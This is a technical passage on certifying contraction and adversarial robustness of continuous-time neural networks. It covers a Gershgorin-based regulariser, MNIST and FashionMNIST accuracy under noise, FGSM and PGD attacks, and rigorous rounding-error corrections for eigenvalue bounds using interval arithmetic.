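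where ρ sets the desired contraction. It comes from the Gershgorin theorem, which bounds eigenvalues by row sums, and its cost doesn't depend on the size of the image.

The condition is hard to meet. With the paper's values (slopes in [0.1, 1] and ρ = 2), the penalty is zero only if c is at most −10 minus five times the sum of the other absolute weights, counted as in S. Training can stop before the penalty reaches zero, so a certificate requires evaluating the formula on the trained weights.

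The experiments used ten standard and ten regularised networks trained on each dataset. The table shows mean accuracy in per cent. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that takes many small gradient steps.

| Test images | MNIST, standard | MNIST, regularised | FashionMNIST, standard | FashionMNIST, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98 | 98 | 88 | 88 |
| Gaussian noise, deviation 0.2 | 45 | 79 | 47 | 72 |
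| FGSM, size 0.03 | 42 | 68 | 13 | 28 |
| PGD, size 0.03 | 36 | 66 | 11 | 26 |

The gain does not seem to come from gradients that mislead the attacker. Under FGSM attacks of size 0.03, the regularised MNIST networks were 88% accurate on images made to attack the standard networks, compared with 68% under direct attack.

Guaranteed contraction can explain only a small part of the gain. The paper calls ρ the contraction rate, but the guaranteed rate is ρ/2, because the condition bounds the eigenvalues of J + Jᵀ by −ρ, where J is the Jacobian. With ρ = 2 and the model's final time of 0.1, this rate shrinks distances by just under 10%. Accuracy also changed little when the team varied ρ between 0.1 and 15. The penalty may help mainly by preventing the expansion that ordinary training allows.

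A designer can also avoid penalties by using Kuang and Lin's parameterisation. Training then only has to recompute a product of row-sum or column-sum norms after each update, which takes about as much computation as one evaluation of the network. Even the repeated eigenvalue searches of Guglielmi and colleagues are practical for a 64-unit layer. For larger models, one can train with the faster bound and run a tighter method once at the end.

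### Rounding error

Rounding can make a computed bound slightly smaller than the true value, and the bound is then no longer guaranteed to hold. For row sums, adding an upper limit on the rounding error to the result corrects this, with a little extra for the rounding in that addition. For a sum of 1,000 numbers, the limit is about 10^−13 times the sum of their absolute values in double precision, and about 6 × 10^−5 times that sum in single precision, which is common in training.

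An eigenvalue routine returns a number that may lie on either side of the true eigenvalue. Power iteration is worse in this respect, because its estimate of a largest singular value approaches from below, so stopping early gives an invalid bound. To prove an upper bound for a symmetric matrix S, choose b slightly above the computed eigenvalue and use a Cholesky factorisation to find a matrix R with RᵀR ≈ bI − S. Then compute the residual

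E = bI − S − RᵀR

in interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number and rounds them outwards. RᵀR is positive semidefinite whatever errors R contains, so the largest eigenvalue of S is at most b + ‖E‖, and the largest absolute row sum of E bounds ‖E‖. The extra work is of order n³. Packages such as Intlab, which *Computing the spectral decomposition of interval matrices* uses, provide the interval operations.

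A semidefinite solver stops when its constraints hold approximately, so Xu and Sivaranjani test the matrix condition after each layer. If the condition fails, they switch to a simpler variant and finally to the closed form. They also cap the size of the multipliers. The test catches solver failures, but a strict proof also has to account for rounding in the test and in the closed form.

For a single firing-rate layer with slopes in [0, 1], the verifier can repair the solver's output instead of rejecting it. Given any positive definite P and any diagonal T with positive entries, b is valid if

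2bP + PC + CP − ½(P + WᵀT)T⁻¹(P + TW)

is positive semidefinite. The verifier increases b until the residual method proves this, and uses the same method to confirm that P is positive definite. A badly conditioned P makes the repair more expensive, because a residual of size r may require raising b by r divided by twice the smallest eigenvalue of P.

These corrections usually change the bound very little. At T = 1, an error of 10^−10 in b changes e^(bT) by about one part in 10^10. The corrections matter most when a test leaves no margin, as when training stops as soon as the computed eigenvalues are no longer positive. Requiring eigenvalues below −10^−6 leaves enough margin for a rigorous check in double precision, unless the matrix entries are very large.
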